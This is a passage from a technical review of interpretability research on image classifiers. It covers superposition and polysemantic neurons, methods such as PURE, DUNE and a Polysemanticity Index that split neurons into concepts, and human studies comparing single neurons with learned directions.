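If only one feature is present, the reconstruction is perfect, because removing negative readings removes all the interference. Without that step, a dog alone would give an error of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. When two or three features are present, the interference causes errors.

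The alternative is to give dog and car a neuron each and not store bird at all. The network's best guess for bird is then always its average value. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average errors are

$$\text{shared: } 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3, \qquad \text{separate: } p(1-p)$$

| Probability that a feature is present | Error when three share | Error when bird is left out |
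|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |

Sharing is worse for common features but about 65 times better when each feature is present only 1% of the time. The two errors are equal when $p$ is one third. As $p$ falls below that point, the better arrangement changes abruptly from separate neurons to three overlapping directions.

Elhage and colleagues call this kind of jump a phase change. They studied it using two features and a single dimension to store them in, varying how sparse the features were and how important one was relative to the other. Both their calculations and the trained networks showed abrupt boundaries between three outcomes: the network did not store that feature, stored it in superposition, or stored it in its own dimension.

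### From overlapping directions to polysemantic neurons

The two "neurons" in the example can have negative values, unlike those in an image classifier. Rotating their values and adjusting the weights to match would also leave the reconstruction unchanged, so neither neuron's direction is special. Elhage and colleagues therefore built further models in which the hidden neurons also turn negative sums into zero. In these models, features tended to line up with individual neurons. Within the same model, some neurons represented one feature and others represented several. The share of these polysemantic neurons rose as the features became sparser.

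One of these models had to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the model approximated the absolute values of more than 20 by sharing neurons between features. Superposition can therefore help a network compute as well as store information.

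Many of the mixed neurons had one strong feature and one or more weaker ones. The images that activated such a neuron most strongly would nearly all fit the strong feature, and the weaker ones would appear only at moderate activations. This pattern, which resembles that of the East Africa neuron in CLIP, is another reason not to label a neuron from its top images alone.

Features may not share neurons at random. The toy networks tended to store two features in overlapping directions if the features never occurred together. When there was room, they stored features that usually occurred together in directions that didn't overlap. This fits the InceptionV1 circuit, since dogs and cars seldom appear in the same place. Neuron 55 fits less well, because cat faces and cat legs often appear in the same picture. But they are rarely at the same position, and the neuron computes a separate value for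 each position, so the interference may still be small.

### Other explanations for mixed neurons

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, refined the idea of superposition by asking which features would share. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i\cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores it. In the example of dog, car and bird, each feature has a capacity of $1/(1+0.25+0.25)$, or two thirds of a neuron. The total is two, the number of neurons.

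Training divides this limited total among the features. In their mathematical model, a feature has a neuron's worth of capacity to itself if its importance $v_i$ is above some level $\lambda$, which depends on how many features compete for how many neurons. The features that share are those for which

$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

and the network ignores anything less important. The number $k$, the kurtosis, is high when a feature is usually near zero but occasionally large. If $k$ is 21, features share when their importance is between a tenth of $\lambda$ and $\lambda$. If $k$ is 5, the range is only from half of $\lambda$ to $\lambda$, and if $k$ is 3 or less, none share. This would make sense of dogs having the main claim on neurons in InceptionV1, which has to distinguish about a hundred breeds, while cars fit in around them. But the importance of a feature is hard to measure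 in a real network.

Scherlis and colleagues also point out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Two features stored at right angles don't interfere, but if their directions are rotated relative to the neurons, each neuron responds to both, as in the rotated layer described earlier. The layer has enough neurons for both features, and rotating it back would give each feature its own.

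Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance from a network's initial random weights, even when the network has at least as many neurons as features. The weights may push two features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours having few active neurons can then keep them there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

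Such accidents would not be rare. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, on average about five pairs of features would share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would have no feature.

### What the explanations predict for image classifiers

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Superposition | The layer represents more features than it has neurons. Rare features, and those that seldom occur together, are the most likely to share. |
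| Capacity allocation | The most important features have their own neurons, and those of middling importance share. |
| Accidents of initialisation | Some neurons are polysemantic even in a layer with neurons to spare, and the pairings change if one retrains the network from new random weights. |
| Rotated features | The layer has no more features than neurons, and a suitable rotation would separate them. |

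More than one explanation could be true of the same layer. Capacity allocation is a more detailed account of superposition, and chance could determine which features share a neuron when several arrangements work equally well.

The prediction about rare features has some support. Elhage and colleagues report that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth, and features in later layers, such as floppy ears, are rarer than edges. The visualisations by Nguyen and colleagues also lend the prediction some support. But layers differ in many ways besides the rarity of their features, so a better test would compare common and rare features within one layer.

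Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment is evidence against rotation as a general explanation. If AlexNet's features had already lain in random directions, rotation would not have removed so many concept detectors. *Feature Visualization* reports a similar impression from InceptionV1, where random directions often looked meaningful, but less often than single neurons did. Bau and colleagues measured the whole layer, so a few features could still be rotated relative to the neurons.

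Widening a layer should reduce superposition but might not prevent accidental polysemanticity. The neurons in Bau and colleagues' wider version of AlexNet matched more concepts, as expected if the original had too few neurons for its features. But the experiment didn't count polysemantic neurons, so it can't show whether those that remained were accidental.

Mu and Andreas's igloo edit worked on only one network, which is some evidence that such pairings are accidents. To test this for neuron 55, one could train InceptionV1 several times from different random weights and look for neurons that respond to both cats and cars. If this pairing recurred more often than expected by chance, an accident of initialisation would be an unlikely explanation. The simplest version of that explanation, in which two features land on one neuron, already fits the car circuit poorly because InceptionV1 spreads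 cars over several neurons.

Interference could explain the suppression that Hesse and colleagues found in their 2026 patch experiment, since a car lowers the reading for dog in the worked example. But a classifier also needs suppression to tell similar dog breeds apart, whether or not it uses superposition.

Elhage and colleagues also found that as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause errors. If the same is true of image classifiers, those trained to resist adversarial examples should have fewer polysemantic neurons. Elhage and colleagues are cautious about extending the result to real networks, because adversarial examples have other good explanations.

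The most direct test of superposition is to recover more separate features from a layer than it has neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026) makes this point and warns that a list of neurons' labels doesn't show how many features a layer has or how their directions overlap. Neuron 55's three triggers therefore don't prove that its layer has more features than neurons. Researchers now look for the extra features with sparse autoencoders, but an autoencoder set to learn more features than there are neurons can produce a longer list even if the network doesn't use all of them.

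## Splitting a neuron that serves several concepts

A researcher who suspects that a neuron responds to several concepts can collect the pictures that activate it most and sort them into clusters. If one cluster shows apples and another shows sports fields, the neuron probably responds to both. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that use such clusters to split a neuron into parts. The later methods sort the pictures by which neurons in the layer below made the neuron fire, on the assumption that different concepts activate it through different inputs. The parts are usually easier to interpret than the original neuron. But the methods are unreliable for counting polysemantic neurons, because the number of clusters depends heavily on the settings.

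### Sorting a neuron's top pictures

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) studied a late layer of Inception V3 with 2,048 neurons. For each neuron they analysed, they took the 100 ImageNet pictures that activated it most and described each picture by the average activation of each of the 2,048 neurons. They merged similar pictures into clusters until the clusters were further apart than a set distance, then removed outliers and any cluster with fewer than five pictures. The average of each remaining cluster gives a direction in the layer, which they treated as one of the neuron's concepts.

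Neuron 35 responds to apples and to sports, and the method found a direction for each. Three of the neuron's top pictures also showed a net-like pattern, but a group of three was too small to keep. Neuron 16 responds to elliptical shapes in many kinds of object, and its pictures formed a single cluster.

Neuron 1 responds to underwater pictures. Clustering split these pictures into scuba divers and general underwater scenes, such as coral, at one distance setting, but put them all in one cluster at a larger distance. Nguyen and colleagues could not decide whether a similar neuron in AlexNet detected one underwater concept or several. Clustering doesn't settle the question, because the researcher chooses the distance. O'Mahony and colleagues suggest that concepts may vary continuously within a layer, in which case there may be no correct number of clusters.

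Eight people also evaluated the directions. When shown pictures that scored high on one direction and an intruder from another, they picked out the intruder every time. They agreed with the suggested labels 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the directions are coherent, although the test was small and covered only the first eight neurons. It doesn't show that a neuron's concepts are unrelated, since people could also pick out a scuba diver among pictures of coral. The method also discards pictures that don't fit. For neuron 35, it kept only 52 of the top 100.

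O'Mahony and colleagues report that most of the neurons they analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree. These may include neurons that were split into related concepts, such as divers and coral.

### Sorting by what made the neuron fire

Describing a picture by a whole layer's activations includes information that has nothing to do with the neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of the pictures that activate it most also contain airplanes or boats, which activate other neurons in the layer. Two pictures can therefore seem very different even though the neuron fires for the same reason in both.

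PURE instead measures how much each neuron in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = A_i\,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Here $A_k$ is the activation of the neuron under study, $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in the layer below, and the fraction is the gradient. If an airplane detector has almost no influence on neuron $k$, its contribution is close to zero even in a picture full of airplanes.

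Dreyer and colleagues calculated these contributions for the 100 pictures that most activated each neuron in a late layer of three ResNets. They then sorted each neuron's pictures into clusters, two per neuron in their main tests. They call each cluster a "virtual" neuron, and assign a new picture to the virtual neuron whose average contributions are closest to the picture's own. The network does not change. One ResNet-50 neuron split into a virtual neuron for printed letters and one for orcas, and another split into one for badgers and one for the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs.

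To compare the two ways of clustering, they cropped each picture to the part that activated the neuron and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Clusters based on contributions were more coherent and better separated than clusters based on activations, and almost as good as clusters made directly from the crops with DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

They also used CLIP to look for polysemantic neurons in ResNet-50. They split each neuron's crops into two clusters and compared the average distance between clusters with the average distance within them. The difference was large for "a few hundred of the 2048 neurons", and they conclude that most neurons are fairly monosemantic. But they judged three of five randomly chosen neurons to be polysemantic. If 300 of the 2,048 neurons were polysemantic, a random sample of five would include three or more about 3% of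 the time. They may have been unlucky, or they may have used a looser standard when judging by eye.

### Dividing the neuron's weights

PURE sorts the pictures but leaves the neuron whole, so a researcher can't switch off its response to orcas and keep its response to letters. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), by Robin Hesse and three colleagues, divides the neuron by replacing one channel with several that together do the same job. In *DUNE* (2026), Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, who include Hesse, write that this method needs class labels, leaves a residual channel that people can't interpret, and has so far worked only on convolutional networks. DUNE needs no labels and also works on vision transformers.

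DUNE starts with the positions, in a large set of pictures, where the neuron's activation is highest. For each position it computes a contribution vector:

$$c = W \odot q$$

where $W$ lists the neuron's input weights, $q$ lists the activations in the layer below, and $\odot$ means that corresponding entries are multiplied. DUNE scales every vector to length one, so that only the mixture of inputs matters and not how strongly the neuron fired. It then uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points, leaves ambiguous points out, and decides for itself how many groups there are. If it finds only one group, DUNE leaves the neuron alone.

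Otherwise the neuron becomes $K$ subunits, one for each cluster, and DUNE has to divide every input weight among them. Let $r_j^{(c)}$ be the average contribution of input $j$ in cluster $c$, again after scaling. A set $S$ of clusters wins input $j$ if

$$\rho \cdot \min_{c \in S} |r_j^{(c)}| \;>\; \max_{c' \notin S} |r_j^{(c')}|$$

so every cluster in the set must use that input clearly more than any cluster outside it. With $\rho = 0.5$, for example, it must use the input more than twice as much. The weights are then

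$$w_j^{(c)} = \begin{cases} W_j/|S| & \text{if } c \text{ is in the winning set} \\ 0 & \text{if another set wins} \\ W_j/K & \text{if no set wins} \end{cases}$$

DUNE tries 20 values of $\rho$ for each neuron and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most to its own cluster and least to the others.

Suppose a neuron has weights of 4, 2 and 2 on three neurons that detect fur, strings and brown surfaces. A typical dog activates them at 1, 0 and 1, so the contributions are 4, 0 and 2. A typical violin activates them at 0, 2 and 1, and the contributions are 0, 4 and 2. Scaling both lists to length one gives the two middle columns of this table:

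| Input | Original weight | Use by dogs | Use by violins | Dog subunit's weight | Violin subunit's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 0.89 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Strings | 2 | 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 2 |
| Brown surface | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | 1 |

Dogs win the input from fur and violins win the input from strings. Neither wins brown surfaces, so the subunits share that weight equally. For a typical dog, the dog subunit outputs 5 and the violin subunit 1, which add up to the original neuron's 6. For a typical violin the outputs are 1 and 5. The sum is right for any other picture too, because

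$$4a + 2b + 2c = (4a + c) + (2b + c)$$

whatever the three activations $a$, $b$ and $c$ are. DUNE divides the neuron's constant term in the same spirit, in proportion to each subunit's average share of the weights.

The subunits' outputs have to be added before the network sets negative values to zero. If one subunit outputs 5 and the other −2, they add up to the original neuron's value of 3, but setting the −2 to zero first would give 5. DUNE's subunits can therefore have negative values, which makes them a little harder to interpret.

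Because the parts add up exactly to the original neuron, splitting it can't damage the network. But an exact sum isn't evidence that the split is right. Weights of (1, 1, 1) and (3, 1, 1) also add up to (4, 2, 2), and they separate dogs from violins much less cleanly. The later layers still receive only the sum, so DUNE shows that a neuron combines different inputs but doesn't show that the network can tell them apart afterwards.

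### Whether the subunits are easier to interpret

Bağcı and colleagues measured interpretability in several ways. Their coherence score is the average similarity between the network's own representations of the 100 pictures that most activate a unit, with more weight on the pictures that activate it most strongly. Identical representations would score 100. The simulation score measures how well the presence of a single concept predicts the unit's activation in new pictures, including pictures that activate it weakly. It is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, multiplied by 100.

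The table compares the original neurons, DUNE's subunits and the best result from any sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each measure. In these tests the SAEs had eight times as many features as the layer had neurons, and DUNE produced about as many subunits.

| Network | Coherence: neurons | DUNE | Best SAE | Simulation: neurons | DUNE | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 36.2 | 64.9 | 56.9 | 10.5 | 34.1 | 33.0 |
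| DINOv2, large | 30.1 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 10.1 | 30.2 | 37.2 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 36.4 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 11.3 | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 35.0 | 68.0 | 55.7 | 12.4 | 24.0 | 22.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 9.9 | 32.7 | 30.4 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 33.0 |

DUNE's subunits were more coherent than the original neurons and the SAE features in all five networks. But the best SAE had higher simulation scores than DUNE in three networks, and splitting the neurons hardly changed the score in ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the table. Even the 34.1 for DINOv2 is a correlation of only 0.34, so a concept accounts for about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation. The subunits are more specific than the neurons, but a single concept still describes them poorly.

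Three vision-language models also compared pairs of units and picked the one whose nine top images were more coherent. DUNE ranked first of twelve methods on the labelled ViT-B/16, second on DINOv2 base, and fourth of six in a smaller comparison on ConvNeXtV2.

DUNE's clearest advantage over SAEs is faithfulness, meaning how well the rewritten activations preserve the original ones. In the base version of DINOv2, accuracy stayed at 84.3% with DUNE but fell to between 77.6% and 82.9% with six of the seven SAEs. The seventh preserved accuracy, but its features were less coherent than the original neurons. The advantage was negligible on the labelled ViT-B/16, where no SAE lowered accuracy by more than about 0.2 points.

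To test whether a coherent set of pictures could be a side effect of having more units, Bağcı and colleagues divided the weights of DINOv2's neurons at random among the same number of subunits. These random subunits had a coherence score of 35.7, slightly below that of the original neurons, and a simulation score of 13.4. The clusters must therefore capture real differences in how the neurons' inputs combine.

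They also tested whether changing the subunits changes the output of LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures. For a concept such as cake, they found the units that most supported the answer "yes" to "Is there a cake in the image?" Setting all the supporting subunits to zero removed the concept from 69% of the descriptions, while 56% of the other objects remained. Setting whole neurons to zero removed the concept from only 19%, while 78% of the other objects remained.

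Stronger changes to whole neurons removed more concepts but also damaged the rest of the description. The share of concepts removed times the share of other objects kept was 0.39 for DUNE's best setting, 0.32 for the best SAE and 0.23 for whole neurons. This is good evidence that some subunits isolate a concept's effect on the output better than neurons do, at least in that model.

### How many subunits a neuron has

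The number of subunits varies from neuron to neuron, and Bağcı and colleagues show examples with anything from one to eight. The average depends on two settings: how many positions DUNE collects for each neuron and how small a cluster can be. These are the averages for one layer of the base version of DINOv2:

| Positions collected for each neuron | Smallest cluster allowed | Average subunits per neuron |
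|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1,000 | 4.0 |
| 400,000 | 1,000 | 8.0 |
| 400,000 | 750 | 11.4 |

The network is the same in every row, so these averages can't be the number of concepts a neuron has. Bağcı and colleagues don't present them that way, and they adjusted the settings so that DUNE would have about as many units as the SAEs.

At the first setting, DUNE split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons, or 88%. This is a much larger share than the few hundred out of 2,048 that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet-50, but the figures are hardly comparable because the networks differ and PURE used only the top 100 pictures for each neuron. DUNE drew its positions from two random places in every ImageNet training picture, so 60,000 positions are about 2% of the total and 400,000 are about 16%. It therefore includes much weaker activations, which may show concepts that never reach the top 100, or may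 be responses to things that only vaguely resemble the neuron's main concept.

A minimum cluster size has the opposite effect. A concept that activates the neuron strongly at only 500 positions can't form a cluster of 1,000, so DUNE would miss it or merge it with something else. In its main tests, PURE divides every neuron's pictures into two clusters, even if the neuron detects only one thing. Two clusters are also too few for at least two ResNet-50 neurons that appeared to have three triggers.

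Bağcı and colleagues varied the clustering settings one at a time and found coherence scores between 54 and 62, all well above the original neurons' 36, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular setting. But coherence can also rise when a method divides one varied concept too finely. If a dog neuron were split into husky and poodle subunits, they would be more coherent than the original neuron, although most people would say that it detected a single concept, dogs.

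### When inputs and concepts don't match

Clustering by inputs can also split a neuron that detects one thing. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways that lead to the same later neurons. PURE or DUNE would probably divide such a neuron into left-facing and right-facing dogs, because each orientation activates it through different earlier neurons. The split would correctly describe the wiring, but the neuron isn't polysemantic.

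The opposite mistake is possible when neurons in the layer below are themselves polysemantic. InceptionV1 spreads its representation of cars over neurons that mainly detect dogs. A later neuron that responded to both dogs and cars might receive both signals through many of the same inputs, which would make the two concepts harder to separate.

Dreyer and colleagues found cases in which grouping pictures by contributions gives different clusters from grouping them by appearance. One ResNet-50 neuron seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters, so a researcher who relied on it would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weakness of using CLIP to evaluate their method. PURE went wrong on other neurons, where many of the top pictures showed a single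 class, such as lacewings. Those pictures had such similar contributions that they formed one cluster, and all the remaining pictures went into the other.

The random split shows that DUNE's clusters aren't arbitrary, but not that they represent separate concepts. Running DUNE on well-understood neurons, such as InceptionV1's curve detectors, would be a stricter control. If it divided these into several subunits, a high average number of subunits in other neurons would be weak evidence of polysemanticity.

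Splitting could also help find collaborative neurons. Bağcı and colleagues note that subunits from different neurons may encode the same concept, because DUNE splits each neuron separately, and they treat this as redundancy that could be removed. But if 20 neurons each had a dog subunit, they would be good candidates for a collaborative group, even if they all responded to other things too.

### Comparing clusters with chance: the Polysemanticity Index

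Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure polysemanticity directly. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and pictures from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each neuron in two late stages of the network, called layer3 and layer4, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, described each patch with CLIP, and sorted the patches into between two and five clusters. The index combines three scores:

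- **Separation** ($S$) compares each patch's average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b$. The score is the average of $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, for whichever number of clusters makes it highest.
- **Class alignment** ($Q$) measures how closely the clusters match the pictures' class labels, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match.
- **Distinctness** ($D$) uses CLIP to compare each cluster with 1,602 phrases. It is the gap between the best and second-best match, averaged over the clusters.

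Each score could be above zero by chance, so they compared it with 20 randomised versions. If these have an average of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the calibrated version of $S$ is

$$\hat S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S-\mu)/s}}$$

and they calibrate $Q$ and $D$ in the same way. A score at the level of chance becomes 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations above chance becomes 0.88. The index is the product

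$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S \cdot \hat Q \cdot \hat D$$

which is 0.125 if all three scores are at chance, and 0.68 if all three are two standard deviations above it.

A random neuron from layer4 has a higher index than a random result from the chance comparison 98.7% of the time, and a random neuron from layer3 does 94.0% of the time. (The text of the paper also gives 0.599 for layer4, apparently by mistake.) These figures show only that the top patches have more structure than the randomised versions, not that 98.7% of the neurons are polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar set no cut-off for calling a neuron polysemantic and don't report what share of neurons are, so the index can be used to rank neurons but not to tell how common polysemantic ones are.

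The comparison with chance also has a serious flaw. Gupta and Kumar say they randomised the separation score by rotating the CLIP descriptions of all the patches together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so the clusters and their separation should stay the same, apart from small differences caused by how the clustering program starts. The calibrated score would then be about 0.5 for every neuron. Yet they report that it perfectly distinguishes real neurons in layer4 from chance, so either they did something else or the result has another cause.

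The other two scores don't measure whether a neuron's concepts are related. If a neuron responded to huskies and poodles, and each breed formed a cluster, the clusters would match the class labels well. Distinctness measures only whether each cluster has one clear name, not whether the names differ, so two clusters that both matched "dog" could score highly. In practice, the index correctly gave a lower score to a neuron that fires consistently for dog faces than to one that responds to column-like structures and foliage, but this is only one comparison.

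The rankings are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches for each neuron instead of 50, the new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the old one. When they changed CLIP's text encoder, the new distinctness scores had a correlation of about 0.21 with the originals. They acknowledge that the index depends on CLIP's vocabulary and that using only the top patches may miss concepts that activate a neuron moderately.

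Neurons in layer4 scored higher than those in layer3, and the layer4 median was above three-quarters of the layer3 scores. This agrees with Elhage and colleagues' report that polysemantic neurons become more common with depth in InceptionV1. But the index would probably be higher in later layers anyway, because class labels and CLIP's phrases both suit objects better than textures or simple patterns. Gupta and Kumar report that the top-scoring neurons in layer3 respond to textures and simple patterns, while those in layer4 respond to whole objects or their parts.

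Finally, they tested ten high-scoring neurons from layer4 by replacing the patch of a picture that most activated each neuron. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. A patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it significantly, as did a patch from an unrelated neuron. Pasting a patch from the same cluster elsewhere in the picture barely changed the activation at the original position.

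Gupta and Kumar take this as causal evidence that the clusters are real features. It shows that the clusters affect the neuron differently, but the fall in activation is puzzling. Patches from both clusters were among the 50 that activated the neuron most strongly, so either kind should activate a polysemantic neuron. Perhaps a patch from the other cluster didn't fit the rest of the picture. Pasting both kinds of patch onto the same plain background would be a fairer test, because a neuron that responds to both concepts should then fire for either one.

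## Comparing neurons with learned directions in human tests

The researchers who split neurons into parts mostly relied on CLIP or another model to judge whether a set of pictures had something in common, but others have asked people. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared single neurons with learned combinations of neurons and found that people understood the combinations somewhat better. This is moderately good evidence that concepts in image classifiers often lie along directions that involve many neurons. But in late 2026, one of the researchers who had made polysemantic neurons famous argued that the field had misread them and that neurons are the right units to study.

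### How researchers learn directions from activations

Net2Vec needed labelled pictures of dogs to find a direction for dog, but dictionary learning works without labels. It looks for a set of directions, called the "dictionary", that can be added together in different amounts to reproduce a layer's activations.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small extra network. In a common version, it computes

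$$f = \max\big(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

where $x$ lists the neurons' activations, $f$ lists how active each learned feature is, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

so the SAE loses points for reconstructing the activations badly and for using many features at once. There are usually several times as many features as neurons, which leaves room for the extra features that superposition predicts.

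Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) starts from a table $A$ with one row for each picture and one column for each neuron. It approximates the table as

$$A \approx Z D^{T}$$

where no entry of $Z$ or $D$ can be negative. Each column of $D$ is a direction, and $Z$ gives the amount of each direction in each picture. Directions can therefore add to one another but never cancel out. Here is an invented example with three neurons and two directions:

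| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Amount of direction 1 | Amount of direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog in a car | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron B fires for both dogs and cars. The directions (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) reproduce every row exactly and separate the two concepts. In this example, no other pair of non-negative directions would work, apart from scaled versions of these. Real activations never fit exactly, and the researcher has to choose the number of directions.

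### Testing people's understanding of single neurons

It is hard to define what makes a neuron or a direction "interpretable" for the same reason that it is hard to define what counts as one concept. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) points out that nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories, so it measures interpretability from people's judgements.

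The usual test is a task that Borowski and colleagues introduced in 2021 for neurons in InceptionV1. A participant sees nine pictures that activate a neuron strongly and nine that barely activate it, then tries to choose which of two new pictures also activates it strongly. Someone who guesses will be right half the time. Borowski and colleagues concluded that real pictures helped people more than feature visualisations did.

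In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used this task to compare nine vision models. They collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units and found that larger or newer models were no easier to understand. None of the modern models they tested beat InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. For ResNet50, participants were right about 83% of the time.

These tests cover only a tiny share of a network's neurons, so Zimmermann and two colleagues automated the task in 2024. Their program measures how similar each of the two new pictures looks to the example pictures and uses this to predict the right choice. Its results correlated strongly with people's. Colin and colleagues summarise the results as showing that most models have a substantial number of interpretable neurons, and that models differ mainly in how many highly uninterpretable ones they have. An average score can hide this pattern.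 If three-quarters of a network's neurons scored 90% and the rest scored 50%, the average would be 80%, although no neuron scored near that.

### Neurons and directions in ResNet50 and VGG16

Colin and colleagues used the same task to compare neurons with directions in two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They took 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50 and another 80 from 11 layers of VGG16. For each neuron, they found a direction to compare it with:

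1. They collected the 300 pictures that activated the neuron most.
2. They applied a version of NMF called CRAFT to the whole layer's activations on those pictures, and learned ten directions.
3. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten across the 300 pictures.

They ran three experiments, with 481 participants recruited online. After dropping people for reasons such as failing the practice or attention checks, they analysed the responses of 133, 130 and 129 people. Each participant did 40 trials and saw only neurons or only directions.

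In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose correctly without understanding the neuron. Suppose the pictures that activate it show various objects, and the contrasting pictures all show monkeys. If one of the new pictures shows a monkey, the participant can rule it out and choose the other.

For the other two experiments, Colin and colleagues chose contrasting pictures with the same ImageNet labels as the activating ones. If the activating pictures showed dogs, so did the contrasting pictures. Where they couldn't find enough matches, they moved up to broader WordNet categories. The table gives the percentage of correct choices:

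| Network | Contrasting pictures matched by label | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1 | 81.5 |

Directions did significantly better than neurons in all three experiments. The differences look small partly because guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. If people either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about 52% of the matched trials for ResNet50's neurons and about 70% for its directions. For VGG16, the figures would be 54% and 63%. Single neurons are therefore often meaningful to people, but they are ambiguous much of the time.

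Matching the labels widened the advantage of directions over neurons in ResNet50 from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, so shortcuts like the monkey one can't explain it. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that matching had only partly removed the problem. A neuron that detects fish scales is still hard to test, because most pictures of fish show scales.

Directions were easier to understand in later layers, with correlations between depth and ease of understanding of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correcting for multiple tests. So the advantage of directions over neurons grows with depth, which fits reports that polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers.

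### Whether the network relies on the directions

A direction could be easy for people to understand and yet irrelevant to the network. To check, Colin and colleagues multiplied the activation of each neuron or direction by the gradient of the network's output score:

$$\mathrm{GI}(x, v) = v \odot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial v}$$

Here $v$ is the neuron or direction and $f(x)$ is the score for picture $x$. The result is large if the neuron or direction is active and the score is sensitive to it. They averaged the result over the 300 pictures that most activated each neuron or direction. In ResNet50, directions and their matching neurons did not differ significantly in importance, and in VGG16 the directions were slightly more important.

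This answers the simplest form of the objection. But gradients estimate the effect of small changes, so they don't show what the network would lose without the direction, which ablation would test.

### What might favour the directions

Colin and colleagues' method of choosing pictures may have favored the directions. For each neuron, they kept the 2,500 pictures that activated it most and the 400 that activated it least, from a collection of 50,000. They then ranked these 2,900 pictures by the matching direction. The pictures that illustrated a direction were therefore usually in the top 5% for the neuron and also scored high on the direction. FALCON's results suggest that selecting pictures twice matters, because pictures that strongly activated two polysemantic neurons were much more alike than pictures that activated one.

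A simple control would replace the direction with a second neuron from the same layer, chosen in the same way. If people understood the doubly filtered pictures for this neuron just as well, the gain would come from filtering rather than from combining neurons.

Directions may also be easier because they are narrower, as DUNE's subunits may have been. People would find pictures of fluffy white dogs more alike than pictures of dogs in general, even though each set shows a single concept.

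The task also doesn't require people to say what they have recognised. A follow-up by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, proposes two further tests of whether a person can predict where a feature will be active in a new picture and whether they can describe the feature accurately. Someone might manage one without the other. For example, a feature could always appear along the edge of an animal's back but be very hard to put into words.

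### How many neurons a direction combines

Colin and colleagues also measured how close the learned directions were to single neurons. In a layer of $p$ neurons, the score for a direction $d$ is

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \|d\|_1 / \|d\|_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the direction's weights (ignoring signs) and $\|d\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A direction that uses only one neuron scores 1, and a direction that weights every neuron equally scores 0.

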